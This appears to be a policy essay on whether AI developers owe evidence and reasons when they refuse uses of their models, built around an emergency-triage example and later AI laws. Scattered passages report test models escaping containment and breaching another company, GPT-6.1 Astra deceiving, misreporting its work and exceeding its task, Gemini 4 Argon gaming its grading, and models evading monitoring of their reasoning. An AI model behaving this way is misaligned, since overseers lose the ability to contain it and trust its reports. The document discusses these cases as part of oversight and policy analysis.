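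In one case, the UK arm of a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas without the expertise to check these results and without first asking for an expert opinion. Experts later disagreed about the method, and estimates of its error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

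Raji and colleagues conclude that mass deployment should require, at a minimum, adequate assessment and honest communication of the results. They do not discuss justifying a refusal, but they object to assuming how well a system works, and a developer that assumes its model would triage badly is also doing that.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They checked eight consequential examples, including the COMPAS reoffending tool, for seven flaws, such as training data that doesn't match the people the system is used on and the lack of a workable appeal. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They think technical fixes can't remove these flaws, so they want any such system to be presumed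 illegitimate until the people deploying it have answered each objection.

The evidence is less uniform than the figure of 56 suggests, because "partial" evidence can come from a closely related system or from the researchers' own analysis. Triage by a language model also fits the category only partly, because it judges how ill a patient is now as well as what may happen next. The presumption still has some force here, since Wang and colleagues set a higher bar where the consequences are severe and people have little choice, and both conditions hold in an emergency department.

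Wang and colleagues come closest to addressing refusal when they discuss alternatives. They write that a flawed system may still be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. Anyone applying this test has to consider what happens to people without the system. But the test only offers a defence for deploying a system and doesn't require anyone to justify declining to deploy one. Wang and colleagues also rely on the principle that power always requires justification. That principle could be extended to a developer that decides which hospitals may use its models, though Wang and colleagues don't extend it that way.

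Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* that developers should justify using AI at all. They call their approach "pro-justice" because it draws on feminist and other theories about unequal power. Their toolkit for companies asks a team to define the problem, explain what AI would contribute, compare it with the best existing practice and respond to past criticisms and incidents. It also provides "exit doors", real examples of companies deciding against AI, such as one that chose not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product.

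Nobody has to justify opting out, and Hollanek and colleagues hold that the people affected by an AI system may legitimately reject it. This supports patients who don't want a model to triage them, but it gives less support to a developer that refuses on their behalf without asking them. A team that worked through the four tasks before stopping would also have already written down most of its reasons.

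None of this work addresses whether refusals need justification, probably because, as Sharma notes, organisations rarely choose not to deploy AI, so critics have concentrated on getting them to refuse more often. The omission is not an argument that refusals need no justification.

### A default and a duty to look

The developer's reply to the hospital has four steps:

1. Nobody has shown that the model is good enough for unsupervised triage.
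2. Until somebody does, nobody should deploy it for that.
3. So the developer may refuse for now.
4. So the developer has no duty to look for the evidence.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because a default only determines what happens in the meantime. Someone may still have to find out whether the default is right.

American discrimination law offers a model of how a burden of proof can coexist with a duty to search for alternatives. If an employer's hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage, the employer must prove that business necessity justifies it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company using an algorithm should also have to make a reasonable search for one that discriminates less. Even after a reasonable search, the person suing could win by pointing to a workable alternative that the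 company had missed. The proposed duty falls on companies that use algorithms, so this example doesn't show that developers who refuse a use have a similar duty.

A draft bill from Anthropic separates them the opposite way. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and publish the findings. The government could block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge. If that evidence were inconclusive, the developer could presumably release the model, but it would still have had to test it.

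A criminal defendant may stay silent while the prosecution bears the burden of proof, but this doesn't excuse a developer from justifying a refusal. The default in a trial exists to protect the defendant, whereas the default against deploying untested AI exists to protect patients and the public rather than the developer.

None of this shows that the developer has a duty to assess, though the burden of proof is compatible with one. Any such duty would have to come from the interests of the patients who might benefit. It would matter to them because a burden of proof on deployers produces evidence mainly where someone expects to profit from deployment. A developer will pay to test a model for a lucrative use without being told to. If a use would mostly help people who can't pay much, or would bring the developer more blame than revenue, the evidence may stay missing for years, and the developer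 can keep truthfully saying that there is none.

### Other reasons to refuse without a test

Besides appealing to the burden of proof, the developer may argue that a weak test is worse than none because people will trust it. Epic, a large American health-technology company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It claimed the tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, as Wang and colleagues recount. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

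Epic's case shows that a developer's own figures can mislead hospitals for years. But it took another test to reveal the problem, and the damage came from relying on the first figures in places where nobody had checked them. A developer can prevent much of this by agreeing beforehand not to deploy on the basis of a weak test, and by relying on a test only when its false-pass rate is below the break-even point. Some danger remains because people remember a good score longer than its warnings.

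A second worry is that testing a model for an ability may help to create it. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may need to use a version without safety training, or train the model further on the task, to find out how much it could help an attacker. Evaluators who do this thoroughly for biological weapons will end up with a more dangerous model. Testing can also cause harm directly. CBS News reports that two models OpenAI was testing in the summer escaped their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face.

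This worry is serious when the ability itself is dangerous. Even then, it is mainly a reason for better containment, because a developer still needs to know what its models can do. OpenAI says that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The worry has little force for triage, because the hospital would welcome it if the trial made the model better at recognising emergencies.

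A better objection is that a large developer may receive thousands of requests and can't run a trial of several months for each. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, holds that companies should have to prove their systems perform as claimed, but it considers mandatory certification of every AI system impractical. It also reports a concern that compulsory licensing would favour established companies by making it harder for start-ups to enter the market. A duty to assess every request could have the same effect.

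But many requests are alike. Suppose 400 hospitals want the same permission and a full trial costs $2 million (both numbers are invented). Separate trials would cost $800 million. Full trials at five varied hospitals, with a $50,000 local check at each of the other 395, would cost about $30 million. Sharing trials wouldn't help a customer with an unusual request, which a developer could reasonably turn down after reviewing the existing evidence. The objection therefore supports a duty that depends on the stakes, the chance of success and the developer's size.

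It is also hard to say when a developer has tested enough. Raji and colleagues discuss this problem in product liability law, where courts struggle to say how much testing is reasonable because no amount can guarantee that complex software has no bugs. They answer that courts can at least deal with systems that fail at their basic function. Similarly, if a model did badly on the cheap test on past cases, the duty to assess could end there.

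The developer may also fear that once it agrees to test, customers will pressure it to pass the system. By the end of a shadow trial, the hospital has spent months of staff time and may have told its board to expect savings, and the developer would like the sale. Raji and colleagues warn that companies have clear conflicts of interest when they audit themselves and rarely share the results outside the company.

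Refusing to test is an odd solution to this problem, because customers can also press a developer to drop an untested ban. It would be better to set the standard beforehand and have someone else evaluate the result. Who pays the evaluator matters too. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as this didn't affect their independence. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic separately proposed to California that a pooled, state-run fund pay evaluators. The second arrangement is safer because an evaluator doesn't risk losing its fee if it disappoints a company.

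Contracts can also protect unwelcome findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms under which the evaluation group Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of the published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz still thinks the agreements with outside assessors fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. All these schemes concern severe risks from powerful models and would need to be adapted for a dispute over triage.

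Finally, the developer can say that the hospital should do the testing and pay for it. This is largely right, because the hospital has the patients, and Raji and colleagues recommend that buyers set their own performance requirements before purchasing a system. Anthropic's and OpenAI's medical rules may even allow the hospital to start without special permission, since they restrict acting on a model's output without human review, and nobody acts on the output in a shadow trial.

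But the hospital still needs the developer's cooperation, and it has little reason to pay for a trial if the developer may ignore the result. Some hospitals can't afford a trial, and they may be the ones the model would help most. William Bolster, the truck driver, couldn't afford his assessment either. The ruling that the authority should have paid for it rested on disability rights, so a developer has no equivalent legal duty to a poor hospital, but the hospital has the same practical problem as Bolster.

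### Why a pass would not settle the matter

If the model passed every test, the developer would know that it can triage well, but would still have to decide whether to allow it to. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, treat these as separate questions in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare an AI system to an employee who is fully able to do a task but must still ask for approval.

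The method gives a system two ratings. The first is its capability level, from C1, for a tool that gives results when someone calls on it, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. The second is the autonomy it is allowed, from A1 to A5. Capability sets only an upper limit on autonomy, so a C4 system can receive A4 at most. Reviewers then consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the system in its current form. The last column below applies the levels to the hospital.

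| Allowed autonomy | What people do | In triage |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Call on the system for single tasks | A nurse has the model summarise a patient's answers |
| A2 | Make the decisions, with the system's advice | The model suggests an urgency level and a nurse decides |
| A3 | Supervise the system's actions | The model orders the queue and a nurse can reverse it |
| A4 | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions | The model triages alone and calls staff when it is unsure |
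| A5 | Set policies | The model runs the flow of patients through the department |

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that their company, ExxonMobil, deliberately holds one level below the limit. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can independently verify its outputs and a sizing mistake is very hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Both examples come from one company, and Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the limits prevented any harm. ExxonMobil was also deciding about its own uses, so the method doesn't cover what a developer owes a customer it turns away.

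The capability levels describe the kind of work a system can do, but not how often it makes mistakes. A model could be a clear C4 and still miss one emergency in twenty. The hospital's trial would therefore matter mostly at the second stage, as evidence about risk. It could change the decision there, but other considerations would remain. A nurse can call back a patient the model has left in the waiting room, but may never find one who has gone home. The hospital may also be unwilling to answer for deaths that none of its staff could have prevented.

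So a developer can accept that its model passed and still refuse, if it has a reason other than missing evidence. It would have to tell the hospital that reason, for example that nobody had agreed to take responsibility for the model's mistakes, and the hospital could then try to solve that problem.

Zheng and colleagues assess capability first, which makes sense when a review panel can do it quickly. When assessment takes a trial of several months, the developer and the hospital should start with the questions about permission that they can answer without data. They may find that neither would accept responsibility for unsupervised triage but both would accept a nurse approving each decision. The hospital should then run its trial with the nurse included, because that is the system that would be used on its patients.

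## Whether a developer owes outsiders its reasons

Giving reasons is useful because a hospital that knows why the developer refused can try to address the problem. It is harder to say whether the developer owes the hospital those reasons, since most businesses can turn a customer away without saying why.

The argument for such a duty can be put together from complaints that critics usually make separately:

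1. A few companies control access to the most capable models.
2. Outsiders can't check a company's claim that its model is too dangerous or too unreliable for a use.
3. A company can gain commercially from a refusal that it presents as a safety measure.
4. Anyone who controls something others need, and who could gain by refusing it on grounds they can't check, owes them a reason specific enough to test.
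5. So AI developers owe reasons for their refusals.

The first premise is weaker if the hospital can download a nearly equivalent model and run it on its own computers, and stronger if every leading company has the same ban. The second premise is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company can use. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale, though only with its safeguards on.

### Safety as a pretext

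The third premise is the most contentious. Suppose the developer tells every hospital that unsupervised triage is unproven, then launches its own triage service a year later. The refusals may have been sincere, and the developer may have spent the year testing. But the refusals also kept competitors out of the market, and a hospital that received only a form letter can't tell whether that was their purpose.

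A stated reason makes this kind of pretext harder to keep up. If the developer wrote that no evidence showed that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, the hospital can ask whether the new service meets that standard. A developer that cites only "safety concerns" commits itself to almost nothing, but a specific reason commits it to treating similar cases alike, including its own products.

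A refusal can also work as advertising, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. OpenAI faced this suspicion in September 2026, when it scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected people to say the company only wanted to excite investors and the public. Jackson accepts that alarming talk from AI executives has made their products seem more powerful, but doubts that this was the motive here. Many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The announcement also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

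The cost of a refusal to the developer is some evidence of its motive. Withholding a flagship model is expensive, so the stated reason is probably not a pretext. Forbidding one use by one hospital costs a large developer very little and may save it a lawsuit. Pretext is therefore harder to rule out in small refusals, which also attract the least attention.

### Why a developer might keep its reasons to itself

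The simplest argument that a developer owes outsiders no reasons is that companies may choose what they sell. A reader commented under Jackson's article that OpenAI created the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. American competition law gives this view some support. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a seller's right to decide whom to deal with, provided the seller did not intend to create or maintain a monopoly.

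But someone can be free to refuse a request and still have a duty to explain the refusal. American lenders may turn down a loan application, yet the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons, which help the applicant notice discrimination, correct an error or apply again later. The example shows that such a duty is workable. But Congress imposed this one by statute because of a history of discrimination in lending, so the example doesn't show that AI developers already have a similar duty.

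A more serious reply is that disclosing reasons can be dangerous. If a developer explains exactly how its model could help someone make a pathogen, the explanation may itself help them slightly. A thief can learn which model is worth stealing even from a vague statement. Publishing test questions also spoils the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Developers already have ways to limit these risks. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, gives a score of 74% on 87 expert questions about radiological and nuclear threats. It lists the topics and says who wrote the questions, but doesn't print them. It also treats a published set of biology questions as contaminated, since a model could have seen them before. So a developer can report what it tested and how the model did while keeping the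 dangerous details private. For a newly discovered software flaw, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report, which reveals nothing useful to an attacker. Once the flaw is fixed, the developer can release the report, and anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published.

These methods don't work when it would be dangerous even to reveal that a model has a certain ability. In that case, a developer could show its evidence in confidence to a government institute and publish only the institute's conclusion. The public would have to trust the institute, but would no longer rely on the company alone.

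Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a detailed account of a model's failures may show competitors how the company trains and tests it. This is a fair objection to publishing methods, but hardly one to telling a hospital which benchmarks the developer looked at and why it found them inadequate. The developer can explain the triage refusal without disclosing how it trained the model.

Companies might also respond to a duty to give reasons with boilerplate, since their lawyers would probably draft a paragraph vague enough to fit every refusal. To be useful, the duty would therefore have to specify what a reason must contain. Recent decisions by AI companies show which details tend to be missing.

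### Five decisions

Of the five decisions below, three involve whole models, one involves a way of supplying a model, and one involves a type of request. The second column uses the four grounds for refusing: a failed test, a known danger, a use that is wrong in itself, and an untested use.

| What the developer withheld | Likely ground | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research model from outside software developers, February 2025 | Untested | Results of three persuasion tests and their shortcomings |
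| Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, April 2026 | Known danger | That the model was too good at finding software bugs |
| Claude Fable 5's full help with AI-research requests | Unclear, because the limits were secret | Nothing at first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers, September 2026 | Failed test | The two areas where the model fell short |
| Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, September 2026 | Safety concerns, a label that fits several grounds | The restriction, then a safety account two weeks later |

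### The deep research model and persuasion

OpenAI's decision about deep research comes closest to a developer refusing a use because it lacked a validated test. In February 2025, OpenAI offered the tool to ChatGPT subscribers but kept the model out of its API, which other companies use to build models into their own products. Press reports at the time linked the restriction to OpenAI's work on its persuasion tests. The persuasion section of the system card confirms that OpenAI was rethinking the tests but doesn't mention the API.

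OpenAI had run three tests. In the first, people graded replies to opinions posted on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. A reply from any of the models, including deep research, had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a random human reply. In the second, deep research played a con artist trying to get money out of another model, GPT-4o, and received a payment 36% of the time. In the third, it tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word and succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 62% for a smaller model, o3-mini.

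OpenAI rated the persuasion risk "medium", a level at which its rules then allowed deployment. It also explained why the tests were inadequate. They measured whether a model could produce persuasive content, and two of the three had no human target. Real influence campaigns also depend on personalising that content, distributing it widely and presenting it to people over time. OpenAI had found that campaigns on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

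This explains well why a test lacks validity, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping the model out of the API. OpenAI considered deep research poorly suited to mass persuasion because the model was slow and expensive, and someone planning a campaign would probably prefer a cheaper one. The company's API already offered o3-mini, which was cheaper and had done much better at the secret-word game. One could answer that a new model deserves more caution than an old one, or that an API makes automation easier. OpenAI may have had one of these reasons in mind, but it didn't include them in the card.

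In the same card, OpenAI responded differently to another missing test. It released the tool even though it had no access to classified information about nuclear weapons and so couldn't assess some of the steps in building one. It acknowledged that its conclusion was limited by what it could test, but said the gap mattered less here because governments tightly control nuclear material, and enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. Because OpenAI published that reason, a reader can compare the two decisions and ask whether persuasion faces any similar constraint.

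Commercial motives could also explain the restriction. Without API access, other companies couldn't use the model to build research tools that competed with the one OpenAI sold. Nothing in the card shows that this was the motive, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the card doesn't say what would end the restriction. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, developers learned from other users that the API had no equivalent.

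OpenAI eventually opened the API to its deep research models, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. It also removed persuasion from the risks that its safety framework tracks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to that removal. The essay accepts that society has to deal with many ordinary kinds of persuasion, but doubts that any society could cope with the most extreme kind the old framework described. After the removal, a developer who had waited for access could reasonably ask whether a better test had reassured OpenAI or the company had stopped regarding the test as necessary.

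### Mythos and Argon

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, it said the model was too good at finding dormant bugs in software. Software maintainers can check a claim like this without the model being released to everyone, because they can confirm whether a reported bug is real. The reason also suggests what could end the restriction, such as stronger safeguards or enough time to fix the bugs. Anthropic released a version to the public in June.

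The Mythos case did not involve a missing test, so it has little bearing on a duty to assess. It is more useful as an example of a reason that outsiders can test. The advertising objection also applies, since many customers would pay for exceptional skill at finding bugs. Confirmed bugs only partly answer that objection, because they show that the ability is real but not that withholding the model was the best response.

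Google's decision about Gemini 4 Argon came two days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google would withhold the model from the public for now but release it to a limited group. In October Google published a fuller account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which reported that the model hadn't sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, but had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training.

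Those findings help outsiders judge the model, but a developer can publish a thorough safety report without explaining how the findings led to a restriction. A hospital outside the limited group would want to know which finding led the developer to exclude it and whether a different result would change that decision.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing bar

OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

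According to CBS News, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described a trade-off: a model that stops at every obstacle respects its limits but is lazy, and Astra was less lazy than earlier models. This explanation is more informative than most refusals because customers learn that the problem came with an improvement they might have wanted. But OpenAI gave no scores and didn't say what standard it applied.

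Researchers generally welcomed the decision but wanted more information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford notes that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what staying within scope means, and asks for a way to find out how companies make these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no carmaker should sell, but adds that the information released doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Unlike the model, cars have published standards for how quickly they must stop, and anybody with a test track can check whether they meet them.

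OpenAI publishes much more about the models it releases. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also includes unwelcome findings, such as evidence that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when researchers told them to try. Some difference is natural, because customers need this information to use a model safely, but the difference lets outsiders examine a decision to release far more closely than a decision to refuse.

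OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That sounds like a version of the reporting problem that helped to stop 6.1, though it may be much milder in 6.2. Without scores for 6.1 or a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether 6.2 met the standard that 6.1 missed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

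Some critics think that even full reasons would not be enough. Jackson calls it negligent to let any private company decide whether a powerful model is safe to release, and wants governments to assess models instead. KBC quotes Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who wants independent, government-approved regulators to check companies' safety work, and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who calls independent testing critical. By contrast, the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks companies should manage safety risks themselves.

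Jackson mainly fears that competition will push companies to release models too early. A government assessor with the power to block releases could prevent that without helping the hospital, because it would have no reason to ask why a company refused a customer. A duty to give reasons would cover both releases and refusals. It would also be less intrusive than Jackson's proposal, since the company would still decide.

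### Restrictions that nobody announces

A customer can ask for reasons only after learning that a restriction exists. Anthropic limited how Claude Fable 5 handled requests about AI research without disclosing the limits, and later reversed course.

One argument for secrecy is that restrictions are easier to work around when people can see them. A user can rephrase a refused request until it succeeds, but one who gets a weaker answer may never realise that a better one was available. Banks and email providers keep their fraud and spam filters secret for the same reason.

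A secret limit does more damage when the system's users rely on its answers. Suppose the developer quietly made its model less helpful with chest pain, and the hospital didn't know. The hospital might run a shadow trial, see poor results caused by the restriction, and conclude that the model couldn't do triage. Worse, a doctor might act on an answer that the developer had deliberately weakened. The hospital couldn't appeal the restriction or switch to another supplier, because it wouldn't know the restriction existed.

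It is also easy to suspect a pretext when a developer limits its model's help with AI research, because some of the people asking for that help work for competitors. Such a limit could be a sincere attempt to slow dangerous progress and still protect the developer's lead. If the developer announces the limit, researchers can measure it, complain that it blocks harmless or protective work, and ask whether the developer's own staff face it too. Otherwise, they can't do any of this until someone discovers the limit.

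A duty to give notice is therefore more basic than a duty to give reasons, and there are fewer good objections to it. A developer can announce that it restricts certain AI-research requests while keeping the filter's exact wording and threshold secret.

### What drug companies must publish

Under American drug law, a company must explain how it handles requests for unapproved drugs, but it doesn't have to grant them. Expanded access, often called compassionate use, lets a patient with a serious illness and no good alternative take such a drug. The patient's doctor has to ask the manufacturer, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also authorise the treatment. The FDA approves about 99% of the requests it receives, so in practice the company's decision matters most.

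Drug companies used to make these decisions with little public explanation, and a patient's chances could depend on publicity. In March 2014, Chimerix refused to give an experimental antiviral to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection. After a few days of protest on social media, Chimerix and the FDA agreed on a small new trial with Hardy as the first patient, and he recovered from the infection.

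Congress responded to such cases in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 561A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Manufacturers of experimental drugs for serious diseases must now publish their policy on these requests. One policy can cover all of a company's drugs, and the company can revise it at any time. Under the statute, publishing a policy doesn't guarantee any patient access to any drug. The table below lists what the policy must contain on the left and what a similar rule for AI models might require on the right.

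| Drug manufacturers must publish | AI developers could publish |
|---|---|
| Contact details for requests | A contact for requests to permit a restricted use |
| The procedure for making a request | What the deployer must submit, such as its safeguards and patient numbers |
| General criteria for judging requests | The standard of evidence for each restricted use |
| How long it expects to take to acknowledge a request | The same, plus a date for a decision |
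| A link to the drug's expanded-access entry in the public trial registry | A list of trials under way for restricted uses |

There is little evidence about whether the drug rule has increased access. The section sets no penalty for a company that publishes nothing, and it doesn't require companies to report how many requests they receive or refuse. The Right to Try Act of 2018, which created a second route to unapproved drugs, requires annual reports to the FDA on the patients treated under it, but no count of those whom companies turned away. Without a count of refusals, nobody can say whether companies grant more requests than before 2016. The only clear improvement is that a doctor with a dying patient now has a better chance of finding out whom to ask and what the company will consider.

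A rule for AI models should therefore go further than the drug rule in some ways. It should require the developer to say which of the four grounds it is relying on, because a hospital can respond to missing evidence but not to a moral objection. If the developer cites missing evidence, it should also state what result would change its decision. The developer should publish yearly counts of requests, approvals and refusals for each restricted use. It could give hazardous details to a government body in confidence.

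A sufficient reply to the hospital could fit on one page. The developer might write that it refuses unsupervised triage because the benchmarks it considered use completed records or simulated conversations, not arriving patients. It might add that it would reconsider after a shadow trial of 3,000 emergencies without a dangerous error, and that its terms already allow such a trial. The hospital could then start the trial, argue that 3,000 is too many, or look for another supplier. If 400 hospitals asked the same question, the developer could publish one answer for all of them, which would take little work.

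The comparison with drugs fails in one respect, because an AI developer may never produce the missing evidence. The publication duty generally begins once a drug enters mid-stage or late-stage trials, or earlier if the FDA has given it certain kinds of priority status. By then the company is usually already testing the drug, because it can't sell it without trials. A patient who is refused can therefore expect an answer from the trials, though perhaps too late. An AI developer can sell its model for thousands of other purposes without ever learning whether it can do triage. Its published policy might list triage as untested, with no trial under way, and still list it that way five years later. A health ministry or a charity could still use that entry to see which trial to pay for.

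## What AI laws and company safety frameworks require

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to test models, keep records or publish explanations when a model is built, released or used. None of the four requires a developer to test a model before refusing a use, or to explain the refusal to the person who asked. American drug law requires companies to publish how they handle requests for unapproved drugs, but no major AI law has a similar requirement for refused uses.

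### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those used to triage emergency patients. Providers, roughly those who develop and market a system, must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires this testing at the latest "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". But the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system's status depends on the purpose its provider specifies. A developer that excludes triage therefore isn't offering a triage system and doesn't have to test for that use.

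The European Commission's text of *Article 6* also requires a provider to document its assessment before marketing a system that it thinks is not high-risk, if the system's use is on the list of high-risk uses. A provider that decides not to market a system does not have to document that decision.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. EU legislators therefore had a problem much like the developer's, since nobody had agreed how to check the systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

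The Act comes closest to a duty to assess in the European Commission's text of *Article 25*. If the hospital turned a general-purpose system into a triage system, the hospital would become the provider and take on the testing. The original developer wouldn't have to run any tests, but it would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the hospital "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The 2026 amendments spelled out this duty to help and added it to the list of obligations whose breach can lead to a fine.

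However, the duty doesn't apply if the developer has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Refusing in this way therefore removes the duty that would have helped the hospital challenge the refusal. The exception applies regardless of the developer's reason for refusing, so it covers untested uses as well as uses the developer considers wrong.

A line in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude high-risk uses. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which "merely asserting" such an exclusion is insufficient if the overall presentation promotes those uses. According to DLA Piper (2026), the presentation includes contracts, usage policies and sales materials. If a developer banned triage in its terms but advertised to emergency departments, its system could count as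 high-risk, and the developer would then have to test it.

The guidelines are only a draft, and they cover how to classify a system, not the exception in Article 25. They still give developers a reason to keep their bans consistent, because a developer that made exceptions for a few promising hospitals might weaken its claim to have excluded triage. The rules may therefore favour a blanket ban over individual assessments.

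The Act may also regulate the hospital's attempt to gather evidence. It exempts research and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which needs prior approval from the authorities. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, gives the example of a system that runs in a hospital and collects live data without displaying its outputs. This is almost exactly a shadow trial, and it could count as real-world testing. The Act limits such tests to six months, with one possible extension of six more. At 10 emergencies a day, a trial of 3,000 emergencies would take 300 days and need the extension.

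(Systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt from the Act altogether, as the European Commission notes in its answers to common questions.)

### The code of practice and two state laws

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements on systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Unlike the high-risk rules, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

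Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Otherwise they must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or not releasing it. Their report on each model to the EU's AI Office must include a section headed "Reasons for proceeding", but the code has no equivalent section for reasons not to proceed.

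The code does require companies to assign responsibility for such decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must fill: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. Companies must also ensure that people in these roles take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". This commitment concerns systemic risk, which a ban on triage would rarely involve, though one could argue that a balanced approach includes noticing needless refusals.

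SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a duty to give notice. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. A general ban on unsupervised triage would belong in that report, but the developer wouldn't have to explain it. A refusal to one hospital wouldn't have to be reported, because it isn't generally applicable.

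SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad triage at one hospital would rarely reach that threshold. A developer that invented a catastrophic risk as a pretext for withholding a model could break this rule. The law therefore requires honesty in some of the reasons developers choose to give, but does not require them to give any.

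New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In a footnote to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) summarises both state laws as requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though that clause, too, restricted only release.

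### Negligence

Where no statute applies, an injured person can sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States currently. Stricter rules cover defective products, but courts haven't settled whether software is a product. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury.

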